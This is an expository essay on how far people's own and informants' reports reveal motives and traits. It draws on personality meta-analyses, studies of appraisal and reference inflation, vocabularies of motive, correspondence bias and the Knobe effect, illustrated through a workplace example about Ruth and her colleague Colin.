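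In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that some people overrated themselves on traits such as intelligence and others underrated themselves, so self-ratings had almost no relation to reality. Vazire rejects the explanation that everybody thinks they are brilliant, since friends' ratings were often more flattering than self-ratings. But friends still rated the cleverest people higher than the less clever ones. A 2019 meta-analysis by Hyunji Kim, Stefano Di Domenico and Brian Connelly also found little general self-flattery. On average, people described themselves about as favourably as those who knew them well did.

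If everyone rated their own intelligence one point too high, the correlation between self-ratings and true intelligence would not change, and a reader could correct the ratings by subtracting the point. Uneven errors are worse, because the reader doesn't know whether a given person is boasting or being too hard on herself. Vazire's essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) explains that several motives distort self-views in different directions. A person may want to think well of herself, but she may also want to confirm what she already believes about herself, even when it is unflattering.

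Other evidence partly supports the model. Vazire and Mehl cite research in which spouses' ratings of patients' hostility correlated with the severity of calcium deposits in the patients' arteries, while the patients' own ratings did not. Hostility is an evaluative trait, and neither spouse's biases can affect a scan of the arteries. In 2019, Jessie Sun and Vazire used audio recordings to check people's reports of how they were behaving at particular moments. The reports agreed with listeners' judgements of how extraverted people were being, but much less with their judgements of how agreeable people were being.

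An earlier test gave the model less support. Vazire and Mehl had research assistants rate how observable and how desirable each of the twenty recorded behaviours was, then tested whether these ratings explained how accurate self-reports and informants were about each behaviour. Observability made no difference, and desirability mattered only for informants, who were more accurate about more desirable behaviours. Vazire and Mehl considered the test inconclusive because the behaviours were too few and too alike. Still, it suggests that the model's dimensions work better for broad traits than for specific behaviours like watching television.

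The model is least helpful for traits that are both hidden and evaluative, and a motive like Ruth's is both. Other people can't see a desire to help newcomers for their own sake, and this desire reflects well on whoever has it. Ruth has information about her motive but may not be objective, and Colin, who may be more objective, has little information. Replying to critics on the National Humanities Center's website, Vazire wrote that the people very close to someone are probably the best judges of such traits, since strangers and even friends find them hard to detect. This was an informed guess, not a result of her experiment. If she is right, Ruth's husband is probably the best person to ask about her motive.

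### Seeing someone often and knowing them well

Connelly and Ones provide much more evidence about which informants to ask. They combined 263 samples in which people rated a total of 44,178 others. In one analysis, they measured self-other agreement, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and another person's ratings of them, on the five broad traits that most personality researchers use. These include conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), emotional stability (not being prone to worry or low moods) and agreeableness (being kind and cooperative). The table gives the average agreement with a single informant, adjusted for some variation in people's ratings from one occasion to the next.

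| Trait | Family | Friends | Work colleagues | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .61 | .51 | .30 | .27 |
| Conscientiousness | .57 | .51 | .24 | .18 |
| Openness | .57 | .50 | .27 | .16 |
| Emotional stability | .54 | .42 | .18 | .10 |
| Agreeableness | .50 | .39 | .31 | .12 |

Colleagues agree with a person about her emotional stability only slightly more than strangers do, even though they may spend forty hours a week near her. Parents have usually known a person longest, but their agreement (.37 to .49) was lower than that of spouses (.53 to .63). Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy matters more than the amount of contact. People seldom discuss their self-doubts with colleagues, who could work near them for years without learning much about those doubts. The difference is smallest for extraversion, which almost anyone can see.

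Seeing someone in private may explain some of the agreement that Connelly and Ones attribute to closeness. People who shared a room agreed much better about conscientiousness (.59) than people who only lived in the same house or dormitory (.32). Students often choose to room with friends, but Kurtz and Sherker studied roommates who had not known each other beforehand. The roommates' agreement was mostly modest after two weeks but had reached the level typical of friends by fifteen weeks, and how well they got on made no difference.

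Agreement between a person and an informant is also an imperfect sign of accuracy. Ruth's husband has heard her describe herself many times, and if he repeats her view, the two will agree even where she is wrong.

Family and friends agreed least about agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness. Funder had expected such traits to be hard to judge because people hide their unpleasant behaviour, which would be a failure of availability. Connelly and Ones's analysis suggested a failure of utilisation instead. Informants interpreted what they saw differently, perhaps because their ratings depended on how much they liked the person. One colleague's opinion of Ruth's kindness may therefore depend a good deal on how well the two get on. Pooling several informants' ratings would help cancel out these personal reactions.

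### Predicting grades and job performance

Connelly and Ones also compared ratings with outcomes. Informants' ratings of students' conscientiousness correlated at .41 with academic achievement, compared with .25 and .18 for students' own ratings in two earlier reviews. For job performance, the correlations were .29 for informants' ratings of conscientiousness and .20 for workers' own. The gap in predicting job performance was widest for openness, at .22 for informants and .04 for workers, and there was no gap for extraversion. Adding workers' own ratings of conscientiousness to informants' ratings improved the prediction only slightly, from .29 to .31.

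The informant figures for job performance came from only six or seven samples of about 1,100 to 1,200 people, while the self-rating figures came from separate studies of tens of thousands. The margins of error overlapped for emotional stability and agreeableness, so informants may have had no real advantage on those traits.

*Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits* (Oh, Wang and Mount, 2011), a separate meta-analysis, reached a similar conclusion. Observers' ratings of all five traits predicted job performance, and did so better than self-ratings. Adding observers' ratings to self-ratings improved the predictions, but adding self-ratings to observers' ratings did not meaningfully improve them. Few studies of this kind existed at the time, so the two reviews probably share some data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they were independent.

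Psychologists disagree about why informants do better here. People may distort their self-ratings, but Connelly and Ones also found that self-ratings predicted the first impressions people made on strangers as well as informants' ratings did. If people generally misdescribed themselves, their self-ratings should have been worse at predicting these impressions too.

Another explanation is that most informants in the job studies were colleagues, who had seen the person at work, whereas her view of herself also took in weekends and holidays. That would explain how colleagues can predict someone's performance while knowing little about her inner life. However, one study of 97 people counts against this explanation, because friends from outside work also predicted job performance much better than self-ratings did.

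A third account comes from Robert Hogan's distinction between a person's identity (how she sees herself) and her reputation (how others see her). Informants report reputation directly. Performance in these studies was also generally measured by someone's rating, although Connelly and Ones excluded cases where the same person rated both personality and performance. If everyone in Ruth's office thinks she is dependable, her colleagues will say so on a questionnaire and her manager will say so in an appraisal, whether or not it is true. Shared reputation probably explains less of the result for academic achievement, which was usually measured by grades.

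### What informants remember

Vazire and Mehl think the informants in their study probably reported a general impression built up over years, rather than recalling specific incidents when they filled in the form. This is an advantage when the question is about a tendency, but a serious problem when it is about what happened on a particular day.

Starting in the mid-1970s, the anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and his colleagues Peter Killworth and Lee Sailer tested how well people remember their dealings with others. They recorded who communicated with whom in groups such as amateur radio operators and office workers, then asked the members whom they had talked to and how much. The answers were poor, and in a 1984 review of this and other research, Bernard and his colleagues concluded that about half of what informants report is probably wrong in some way. This was alarming because social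 scientists had been using this kind of answer to map friendship and influence.

Linton Freeman, A. Kimball Romney and Sue Freeman replied in 1987 that the errors followed a pattern. They had kept attendance records for a series of academic seminars, and they asked people who had been at one session to recall who else was there. People tended to forget infrequent attendees who had been there that day and to "remember" regulars who had been absent. Their answers were wrong about the session but close to the usual attendance over the series.

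Freeman and his colleagues did not dispute that memory for particular events is bad. They argued that memory drifts towards what usually happens, so the same answer can be poor evidence of an event and good evidence of a pattern. But who attends a seminar is a simpler question than whether someone is kind. If an informant has misunderstood Ruth from the start, his memory may drift towards his own theory of her instead of her usual behaviour. If Colin believes that Ruth only helps when the head of department is around, he may sincerely remember the head being in the building on Tuesday when the head was at a conference.

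Suppose Ruth stays late on four evenings out of five. When she has stayed late, Colin later says so 95% of the time. When she has left early, he fills the gap in his memory with her usual habit and says she stayed 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 95/70, or about 1.4, so his statement raises the probability that she stayed on a particular evening from 80% to about 84%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how little a confident memory may add to a guess based on her habits. His statement that she usually stays late could still be quite accurate.

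Memory of this kind is also slow to reflect change. Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, followed 259 American students for about a year and a half, asking the students and people close to them to rate the students' personalities several times. The students differed in how much change they reported, but their reports of change did not correlate with their informants' reports. The informants may have kept an old impression, or the students may have been wrong about how they had changed. Connelly and Ones suggest that old impressions could also explain why parents do worse than spouses, since parents may still be describing the child they remember. A reference from someone who last worked with Ruth ten years ago can be out of date in the same way.

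### Right about conduct, wrong about the reason

Almost all of these comparisons tested whether people could predict behaviour or success. An informant can do that well and still be wrong about why the person acts that way. If Colin says that Ruth is ambitious and her husband says that she is kind, both may correctly predict that she will stay late at work next week. An audio recorder or an appraisal could not show which of them is right.

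An informant's rating might be a useful predictor even if it misdescribes the person. Connelly and Ones found that informants' ratings of students' extraversion correlated .35 with academic achievement, while students' own ratings hardly predicted it. The correlations were strongest for head teachers, referees and interviewers, and much lower or even negative for friends and classmates. Connelly and Ones suspect that the adults saw students being lively and forthcoming in their company and called them extraverted, when the students were really being conscientious about getting ahead. If so, the adults' ratings predicted achievement because they mistook conscientiousness for extraversion.

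The best direct evidence on motives comes from the experiments on helping described earlier, in which people judged their own motives more accurately than observers did. But those observers saw only what the researchers showed them, so the result does not show how well a husband or an old friend would have done. For now, Colin's view deserves more weight on whether Ruth will do her job well than on whether she cares about the newcomers.

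## When does a report serve a social purpose instead of describing a motive?

Other people besides Colin ask Ruth why she stays late. She tells her husband that she would otherwise have to deal with the newcomers' mistakes herself, and on her appraisal form she writes that she is developing the team. Both answers may be true, but the first also helps her avoid a quarrel about dinner, and the second helps her case for promotion. A report's social function is what it does among people, such as excusing someone or keeping a relationship going. This function gives the speaker a reason to make the report whether or not it is true.

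### Answers that satisfy the questioner

The American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive* (1940) that people seldom talk about motives until someone questions an act, usually because it was unexpected. They then give a motive that their group accepts for that kind of act in that kind of situation. Mills called the stock of acceptable answers a vocabulary of motive. He used "motive" for the words themselves, so his theory concerns the motives people state, which may not be the ones that led them to act.

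One of Mills's examples was a medieval monk who wrote that he had given food to a poor but pretty woman for the glory of God and the salvation of his soul. A modern reader suspects a sexual motive. Mills pointed out that this suspicion also comes from a vocabulary, since people in Mills's time readily accepted sex as an explanation. The same is true of Colin's theory about Ruth, because in an office where everyone talks about promotion, ambition is the first explanation people think of for almost anything.

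Mills also thought that vocabularies affect what people do, because someone considering an act wonders how she could explain it afterwards. Melvin Snyder and colleagues tested a similar idea in 1979. They asked people to choose between watching a film beside a disabled person and watching one beside someone who was not disabled. When both places showed the same film, 58% sat beside the disabled person, compared with 17% when the films differed. Most likely, some people wanted to avoid the disabled person but did so only when they could say they preferred the other film. The study was small, but it illustrates how people can have an acceptable motive available before they act and still act from a different one.

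Many later sociologists studied how people talk about motives instead of the motives themselves. Campbell's *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) traces the neglect of motives to this change, and argues that Mills had mainly wanted a study of vocabularies, which nobody had yet carried out. The complaint about neglect seems fair, since Snyder's result is interesting only because his participants probably had a motive they would not have stated.

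### Excuses and justifications

In *Accounts*, Scott and Lyman (1968) studied what people say to explain having done something unexpected or improper. They called these statements accounts and divided them into excuses and justifications. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it, while someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad.

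In *Why My Paper is Late*, Sternheimer (2014) applies the distinction to her own students. A student who blames a broken laptop is making the kind of excuse that Scott and Lyman called an appeal to accident. A student who says she missed the deadline to look after a sick friend is offering a justification by appeal to loyalty. Scott and Lyman also described the "sad tale", in which a person selects, and often distorts, facts from a dismal past to explain what she is like now. Even if every fact in a sad tale is true, the explanation could still be wrong because she has left out the facts that don't fit.

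Whether an audience accepts an account depends largely on what it considers normal. So many students have reported a grandmother's death just before an exam that a lecturer may doubt one who is really bereaved. The lecturer is right that some students make this claim falsely, but neither his disbelief nor a kinder lecturer's belief is evidence about this student.

### Reasons as arguments

People give accounts in response to complaints, but they also give reasons for blameless acts. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments. They distinguish an inference, the usually unconscious process by which a person reaches a conclusion, from an argument, which gives reasons for accepting that conclusion. The steps of the argument need not match the inference. Ruth may decide to help a newcomer within a second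 of seeing their face, then give three good reasons when Colin asks why.

Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary argument starts from the danger of being misled. Listeners protect themselves by considering how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, and by checking what she says against what they already believe. If they don't simply trust her, she has to show them that her claim follows from things they accept. If reasoning evolved for this purpose, people should be good at finding support for their own side and poor at finding objections to it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In their later work, Mercier and Sperber treat justifying one's own conduct as a function of reasoning alongside persuading others.

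The theory also predicts that people will favour choices that are easy to defend. Shoppers are more likely to choose a product when a clearly worse version is sold beside it, because the comparison gives them a reason for their choice. Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that this effect was stronger when people expected to justify their choices to others. This fits Mills's view that before people act, they consider what they could say.

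Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that people often construct arguments for conclusions they reached by intuition, and that reasoning may have evolved for argument. But he argues that people have since come to use it for reflection and important decisions too. Ruth might have weighed her evening plans against the newcomer's deadline, in which case her reasons would describe how she decided. The evolutionary theory cannot establish whether she did so on Tuesday, but it gives a reason to expect that when people are sincerely wrong about their reasons, they will tend to err towards answers they can defend.

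### Deceiving others and deceiving oneself

Some people deliberately shape their answers to make a good impression, which psychologists call impression management. In work published from 1984, Delroy Paulhus distinguished this from self-deception, in which people believe their own overly positive accounts. Perinelli (2026) recounts in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability* that Paulhus later also divided self-flattery by content. Some people present themselves as superheroes, exceptionally able and brave, and others as saints, exceptionally honest and kind.

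If Ruth is managing Colin's impression of her, she may answer more frankly in an anonymous survey. If she has deceived herself, anonymity will make no difference, and she will sound sincere because she believes what she is saying.

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tried to detect both kinds of distortion with social desirability scales. These questionnaires ask about conduct that is admirable but rare, with statements such as "I don't gossip about other people's business". Employers and researchers have taken high scores as a sign of exaggeration and used them to discard or adjust a person's other answers. But a few people really don't gossip, and they would give the same answer as someone who was lying.

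In *Social desirability scales*, McCrae and Costa (1983) compared the self-reports of 215 adults with ratings by their spouses. They concluded that social desirability scales reflected real personality more than a habit of answering flatteringly. For example, high scorers tended to be less prone to worry and low moods.

Connelly and Chang's 2016 meta-analysis, *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*, best explains why both sides were partly right. It combined self-ratings with other people's ratings to separate what the sources shared from what appeared only in the self-ratings. The part found only in self-ratings was associated with worse job performance, as one would expect if it included exaggeration, and social desirability scales did measure some of it. But the scales were more strongly related to conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness.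 An employer who marked down high scorers would therefore penalise many conscientious people as well as some who exaggerate.

Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, wanted a test that did not rely on anyone's ratings, since informants may flatter too. They combined 41 samples, totaling 8,980 people who had filled in a social desirability scale and played an economic game. In the simplest game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another. Scale scores correlated with generosity at only .04 overall, .07 when the money was imaginary and .02 when it was real.

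Lanz and colleagues reasoned that the scales probably measure a mixture of virtue and exaggeration, because a measure of virtue should correlate positively with generosity and a measure of exaggeration should correlate negatively. The prediction about exaggeration is doubtful, since people who exaggerate are less generous than they claim but may be as generous as everyone else. If exaggeration were equally common among generous and mean people, even a perfect measure of it would have zero correlation with generosity. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the scales as measures of virtue than as measures of exaggeration, but it is only moderate evidence, because a decision about a small sum is a narrow sample of anyone's generosity.

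A 2019 study by Müller and Moshagen, which Lanz and colleagues also describe, provides better evidence for a mixture. People with high scores showed a larger gap between how much they said they would give in an imaginary game and how much they gave when the money was real. But they also cheated less on another task.

Perinelli's new evidence comes from 2,648 Dutch adults who answered a ten-item scale every year from 2019 to 2024. People largely kept their rank from year to year, and their scores were consistently related to the five broad personality traits. He takes this as support for treating social desirability as a trait. The data do show a lasting difference between people, but a lasting habit of flattering oneself would produce much the same results, and the personality measures were also self-reports.

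Exaggeration can still be common and harmful. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* followed two small groups of army officer trainees, who filled in such scales when they applied and again three years later. Their scores were higher at application, but they largely kept their rank order. Job applicants, though, seem to exaggerate unevenly enough to distort their ranking. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues compared tests that people took as applicants with tests taken when little depended on the result. In matched studies, the tests correlated with job performance at .27 when the stakes were low and .12 when they were high. The gap was smaller in the larger set of unmatched studies, at .17 against .13, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

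A selector who worries that applicants exaggerate therefore learns more by considering what depended on their answers than by giving them a scale to detect exaggeration.

### When the rater wants something

Informants have their own reasons to flatter. In personality studies, participants usually choose their raters and tend to pick people who like them. Daniel Leising and colleagues called the resulting bias the "letter of recommendation effect" in 2010. Informants at work may also face consequences for what they write.

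In 1987, Clinton Longenecker, Henry Sims and Dennis Gioia published interviews with 60 executives about how they appraised their staff. The executives openly said that accuracy was often not their main aim. They inflated ratings to get someone a larger pay rise, to avoid a confrontation, or to avoid creating a damaging written record for an employee with troubles at home. Some had given a poor performer a good rating so that another department would take him. Less often, they lowered ratings to shock someone into working harder or to build a case for dismissal. In *Delving into the Dark Side*, Gioia and Longenecker (1994) called the appraisal of executives the most politicised event of all.

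*Employee Reactions to Perceived Political Motives in Performance Appraisal* distinguishes ratings that serve the manager from ratings that serve the employee. This distinction matters for judging the manager, but it matters less to someone who later reads the form to learn how well the employee worked, since either kind of rating can misdescribe her.

Managers' admissions in interviews don't measure how much ratings change with their purpose. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) combined 22 studies, with 57,775 participants in total, that compared ratings made for different purposes. Individual studies had split about evenly on whether purpose mattered. Overall, ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay and promotion, were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. If ratings follow a bell curve,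 an average worker rated for a pay decision would score higher than about 63% of workers rated for research. The difference was larger when practising managers rated their real subordinates than in laboratory exercises.

This comparison cannot show which ratings were more accurate, because a manager who fills in a form for a researcher may be careless or too harsh. But the two groups presumably had similar ability, so someone who ignored the purpose of a rating would misjudge the workers.

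Witnesses who testify in return for benefits are an extreme case. A prisoner may receive a shorter sentence for testifying that his cellmate confessed to a murder. The reward gives him a reason to report a real confession, and nearly as strong a reason to invent one. In 2005, Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions examined 111 exonerations of people whom American courts had sentenced to death, and found that informants with an incentive had given false testimony in 51 of them. The figure shows that courts have relied on such testimony in capital cases, but not how often rewarded testimony is false, because the sample included only wrongful convictions.

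Since 1972, American prosecutors have had to tell the defence about any leniency they have promised a witness, so that jurors can take it into account, but disclosure may not be enough. In a 2008 experiment by Jeffrey Neuschatz and colleagues, mock jurors who learned that a witness had an incentive to report the defendant's confession were no less likely to convict than those who did not.

### What the word "dependable" is worth

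A likelihood ratio can show how such pressures affect a report. The figures here are invented. Suppose Ruth has applied for a job, and her former manager's reference calls her dependable. Before reading it, the prospective employer thinks there is a 50% chance that she is dependable.

If referees in Ruth's field are candid, they might call 80% of dependable workers dependable, but also 20% of undependable workers, because they have misjudged them or want to help them. The likelihood ratio is then 80/20 = 4. If the odds that Ruth is dependable start out even, a referee's calling her dependable raises them to 4 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

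Now suppose that praise is customary, and that referees use the word for 95% of dependable workers and 85% of undependable ones. The ratio falls to 95/85, or about 1.12, and the probability that Ruth is dependable rises only to about 53%. An employer who mistook the customary reference for a candid one would be far too confident in her, even though her manager may have believed what he wrote. The same calculation applies to a language model trained to call itself careful.

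The employer learns more when the word is missing. Where praise is customary, referees leave it out for 5% of dependable workers and 15% of undependable ones. That ratio of one to three lowers the probability that Ruth is dependable from 50% to 25%. An omission by a candid referee would lower it only slightly further, to 20%. But omissions are much rarer where praise is customary. If half of workers are dependable, referees there would leave the word out of only one reference in ten, and the employer would learn almost nothing from the other nine.

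The philosopher Paul Grice gave a similar example in 1975. A teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader assumes that the teacher knows more and is willing to write, and concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. That conclusion depends on both assumptions. If Ruth's manager supervised her for only six weeks, or the form had room for only two sentences, he may have left out "dependable" for reasons unrelated to her.

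Some customs let readers recover information that politeness hides. Employees in Germany have a right to a written reference when they leave a job, and courts expect employers to make it both truthful and benevolent. Employers have responded with a code in which "always to our fullest satisfaction" means excellent work, "to our full satisfaction" means average work, and "to our satisfaction" means barely adequate work. All three sound like praise to an outsider. A reader who knows the code can tell which grade the employer gave, though employers still have a reason to give a better grade than the employee deserves.

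### Conventional statements can be true

People often make the mistake of dismissing a statement once they notice its social function. Someone who says "I'm sorry for your loss" at a funeral is following a convention and may also be grieving. Her words are weak evidence of grief, because almost everyone would say them, but they are not evidence against it. Similarly, the customary reference raises the probability that Ruth is dependable by about three percentage points.

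Unflattering admissions, such as Ruth's admission that she wanted a promotion, are usually stronger evidence. American courts rely on a similar idea. They generally exclude second-hand reports of what someone said, but they can admit an absent person's statement if it was so damaging to her interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

What counts as damaging depends on the audience, though. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1840 that Americans liked to explain even their generous acts by self-interest, and often did themselves an injustice. John Holmes, Dale Miller and Melvin Lerner found experimental support for this in 2002. People gave more to a charity when it offered them a candle in return, although the candle held little attraction by itself. The exchange seems to have let them help without having to present themselves as do-gooders. If Ruth's colleagues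 admire ambition and find kindness a little soft, a kind person in her office might well give the conventional answer, "I'm doing it for my career."

A statement can also be more convincing if making it carries a burden or risk. Mercier and Sperber mention the deer's antlers, which are evidence of strength because a weak animal could not easily grow them. Most human statements take little effort to make, but a speaker can sometimes attach a risk to one. A referee who says that he would hire Ruth back tomorrow, and has a vacancy, risks being asked to do it. The burden or risk must be greater for people whose statement is false, or everyone would be equally willing to accept it.

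Ruth could do something similar by asking the head of department to leave her evenings with the newcomers out of her appraisal. If she is only ambitious, this would defeat the whole point of staying late, but if she is kind, she would lose little of what she wanted from helping. Colin should find the request more convincing than anything she has told him so far, unless he thinks she expects the head of department to admire her modesty.

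## How do observers mistake roles and consequences for intentions?

Informants with nothing to gain can still misdescribe a motive. Suppose Colin wants to be fair to Ruth and remembers Tuesday evening correctly. He still has to infer what she wanted from what she did, a step called utilisation in the realistic accuracy model. He may go wrong by overlooking that her role required the act, or by assuming that she intended whatever the act brought about.

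### Opinions written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested whether people take into account that someone was following instructions. In their first experiment, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay about Cuba that either defended or attacked Fidel Castro. They believed another student had written it in a politics exam, and the exam question showed whether the writer had chosen a side or the instructor had assigned it. The readers then answered a questionnaire as they thought the writer honestly would, giving a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). A second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essays as drafts for a college debate.

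| Average attitude that readers attributed to the writer | Defended Castro | Attacked Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam essay, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam essay, instructor set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate draft, writer chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate draft, team adviser set the side | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

In both experiments, the instructions halved the gap but did not remove it. Even an opponent of Castro would write a defence of him if assigned to, so the side of an assigned essay should hardly have affected the readers' estimates. Psychologists call this error correspondence bias, the tendency to infer that a person's attitudes or traits match their behaviour even when the situation would explain it. Popular accounts sometimes overstate the result. In-Mind's *Why do we so often ignore the influence of situations on behavior?* wrongly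 reports that people judged writers assigned to defend Castro to be as favourable to him as writers who had chosen to.

The readers had noticed the instructions. In the debate experiment, they rated the freedom of writers told to defend Castro at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write a speech themselves on a side the experimenter chose, and they still made the same mistake.

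Jones and Harris suspected that a competent defence of Castro made readers think the writer must partly believe it. That would be a fair inference if believers wrote better defences. So in a third experiment, they gave the speakers a list of ready-made arguments. Students listened to recorded speeches for or against racial segregation, and the side still strongly affected the attitudes they attributed to speakers who had no choice. Classes at Carleton College have repeated the essay task for over 20 years, using essays on school vouchers, and most students still think the writers favour the side the instructor assigned them.

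Readers disagreed most about the views of writers who had been instructed to defend Castro. Their estimates of those writers' views also tended to follow their own opinions of Castro, with correlations of .50 in the first experiment and .93 in the second. These correlations are based on only ten and seven people, respectively. If the pattern is real, an informant's account of an ambiguous act partly describes the informant. For example, if Colin would work until eight only out of ambition, he might suspect Ruth of ambition when she stays that late.

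### Questioners and contestants

A role can also give someone a chance to look good. *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes* (Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz, 1977) describes a quiz in which students were paired and randomly assigned to ask or answer questions. Each questioner made up ten difficult questions from their own knowledge, and the contestants answered about four of them correctly. Anyone can look knowledgeable by choosing the questions, and the two students in a pair would have made the opposite impression if they had swapped roles.

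Questioners and contestants then rated their own and each other's general knowledge on a 100-point scale, where 50 stood for the average student. Contestants gave the questioners about 67 and themselves 41. Questioners rated themselves and the contestants almost equally, at 54 and 51. People who watched a re-enactment of the quiz gave the questioner 82 and the contestant 49. These observers sensibly judged the contestant to be about average but overrated the questioner.

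Later researchers have questioned whether this was a failure of reasoning. *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996), an Australian study, replicated the result but suggested that people were following a norm of modesty. Contestants might praise the questioner out of politeness, and questioners might avoid boasting. This could explain the players' ratings but not the observers', since the observers were not rating their own performance.

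In *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, Walker, Christenfeld and Vul argue that the observers judged reasonably. One reason to think so is that an observer may not know how easily an ordinary student can think of ten hard questions. If she believes that few people could do it, she should be impressed. Her mistake would then be about how hard the task is, and letting her write some questions would help more than warning her about roles.

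The quiz concerned knowledge, but roles can mislead people about motives in a similar way. For example, a personnel officer whose job includes refusing requests for leave will seem harsher than he is.

### How general is the bias?

The assigned-essay result is easy to reproduce, but the size of the effect depends on the people and the conditions. In 1998, Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found that Korean and American students both inferred writers' attitudes from essays whose positions had been assigned. After writing an assigned essay themselves, using arguments they were given, the Koreans did this much less, while the Americans hardly changed.

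In the early 1970s, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett made a broader claim, that people explain their own acts by the situation and other people's acts by lasting traits. Textbooks treated this actor-observer asymmetry as firmly established, but it has held up less well. In 2006, Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of it and found an average difference of between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method. After he corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average was zero.

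Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007) explain in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* that the average hid opposite patterns. For bad events, people did blame the situation more in their own case than in others'. For good events, the difference was reversed. The 20 studies that let people explain behaviour in their own words, instead of rating causes on a scale, also found an average difference of 0.32 standard deviations.

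Malle's meta-analysis counts against the common assumption that Colin will explain Ruth's conduct by her character while she explains it by her circumstances. It does not refute Jones and Harris, whose readers only judged somebody else. Observers can make too little allowance for situations even if they make the same mistake about themselves.

Malle and colleagues think the division into person and situation was a mistake. They distinguish an agent's reasons, the beliefs and desires she acted on, from the causal history of those reasons, such as her upbringing, personality or culture. "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" gives a causal history, since Kim did not think "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote". "She thought none of the candidates was trustworthy" gives a reason.

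Their six studies found no sign of the traditional asymmetry but did find others. People cited reasons more often when explaining their own acts than observers did, and observers cited causal history more often. When giving reasons, people cited more beliefs for themselves and more desires for others. Ruth might explain her own act by saying, "He was going to miss his deadline," while Colin says, "She wants a promotion." Both explanations could be true, since Ruth may have believed the first and wanted the second. Beliefs tend to involve details of the decision that an outsider hasn't heard, so Colin may mention only a desire because he did not know about the deadline.

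### When harm makes an effect seem intended

People can also misread an act by looking at its consequences. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. In one version of the story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In another version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent.

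Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 30% said he had intentionally moved them to safety.

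This side-effect effect, also called the Knobe effect, has replicated well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) found a difference of 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) put the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. The harm was called intentional by 90.5%, and the help by 7.5%. The effect may be less dependable in other stories. *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (Rasouli Manesh), a Persian-language study, gave 16 scenarios to 416 Iranian students and reported results contrary to Knobe's asymmetry. It had only 26 students per scenario, so it gives little reason to doubt the chairman result, though it is a reason to test more stories.

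Researchers disagree about the explanation. Adam Feltz's review *The Knobe Effect* sorts the proposals by whether they appeal to people's concept of intentional action. Knobe's proposal does. He found that people blamed the agents for harm (4.8 out of 6) much more than they praised them for help (1.4), and he has since argued that moral judgement is part of how the concept works. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman replied that people understand intention in the ordinary way but call the harm intentional to blame the chairman, because "he didn't do it intentionally" would sound like an excuse. Others, including Thomas Nadelhoffer, think the wish to blame him distorts people's judgement.

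Some explanations do not depend on morality. Edouard Machery suggested in 2008 that people see the harm as something the chairman accepted in exchange for profit. He described a man who wants the largest drink in a shop and doesn't care that it costs a dollar more, or that it comes in a free souvenir cup. Nearly everyone said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but fewer than half said he got the cup intentionally. Paying an extra dollar isn't wrong, so blame cannot be the whole explanation.

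Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo argued in 2010 that breaking a norm reveals more about someone's mind than following one does. Most people would hesitate to harm the environment, so a chairman who goes ahead shows how little he cares about it. Helping it reveals less about him, because almost anyone would be happy to do that. Jones and Harris had similarly reasoned that a freely expressed unpopular opinion is more informative than a popular one. On this view, people may be responding to real evidence about the chairman's priorities.

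Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude that there is almost certainly no single true explanation of the effect, because some people do not show it and its strength varied with gender, migration background and managerial position. That conclusion seems too strong, since one process could affect some people more than others.

Whichever explanation is right, the word "intentionally" is poor evidence of motive. The chairman knowingly accepted the harm, so the word may be fair in that sense, but he said he wanted only profit. A listener who took "he intentionally harmed the environment" to mean that harm was his aim would expect him to choose a harmful programme over an equally profitable clean one, and nothing in the story supports that expectation.

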